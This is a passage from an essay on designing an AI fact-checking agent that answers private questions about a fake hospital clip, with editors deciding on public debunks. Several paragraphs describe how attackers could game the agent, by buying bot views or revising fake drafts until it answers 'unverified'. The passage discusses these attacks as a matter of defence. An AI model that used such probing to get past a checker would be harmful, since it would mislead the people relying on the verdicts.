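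Some people will object to keeping the rules secret. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, notes persistent concerns about the transparency of community-based and AI systems. The agent's operators should publish the questions it asks, the evidence it requires and the number of verdicts it leaves unpublished. They can withhold from the public its list of suspect accounts and the precise signs of coordination, as long as the auditors can inspect them.

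Attackers will still learn much about the rules, so the agent should use rules that work even when attackers know them. Sending more identical requests makes the coordination easier to detect, and buying views achieves little if the agent discounts them.

An attacker who knows this could buy crude bot activity for a fake that already has many real viewers, hoping the agent will dismiss the fake. The agent has to remove the suspicious views and judge the audience that remains, without treating the bots as proof that no real people are watching.

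Attackers could also send the agent drafts of a fake and revise them until it answers "unverified". No part of the procedure fully prevents this, but the agent could make it harder by limiting repeated requests and withholding forensic details about videos it can't find anywhere in public. Sincere people would then sometimes get less informative answers, and the limits wouldn't stop an attacker with many accounts.

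Finally, private answers can reach a mass audience. If 100,000 people ask about the clip, the agent's answers reach twice as many people as the debunk in the earlier calculation, and a mistaken verdict could mislead all of them. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of their answers to questions about news topics. Newer models do better in some tests, but even rare mistakes matter when this many people see the answers.

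Once many separate people, perhaps 500, have asked for a verdict, a person should review it as carefully as they would an article. If most of those requests seem sincere, the fake is also widely known, which strengthens the case for a public debunk. The agent should mention the hospital clip only to people who ask about it, because warning everyone who asks about hospital budgets would introduce the fake to people who hadn't heard of it.

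### Other AI checkers and proposals

Bobek and colleagues suggest that platforms show more clearly how uncertain AI answers are and let those answers cite existing Community Notes. Both changes would fit this procedure. They also suggest using requests to Grok as a signal of which posts need checking. This would be safer if X first grouped coordinated requests.

AI writers already draft notes for Community Notes, but X displays them only after human raters with different views agree. These notes also seem to use raters' time well. According to the R Street Institute (2026), an American think tank, AI-written notes needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human-written ones. The agent could propose a note on the hospital clip instead of publishing an article. The note would correct some viewers without introducing the clip to anyone new.

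*How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) sorts countermeasures by whether they prepare people for false claims, limit exposure to them or respond afterwards. It counts tiplines as limiting exposure and debunking as responding to beliefs people have already formed. But publicly debunking an obscure fake also exposes more people to it.

Full Fact uses AI at an earlier stage, to monitor misinformation across the internet so that a small group of people can find and check the most harmful claims (Full Fact, 2025). The fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* thought AI note writers could support professional fact-checking but not replace it. The agent would do more of the investigation than Full Fact's software does and would answer the people who asked, but an editor would still decide whether the public hears about the hospital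 clip.
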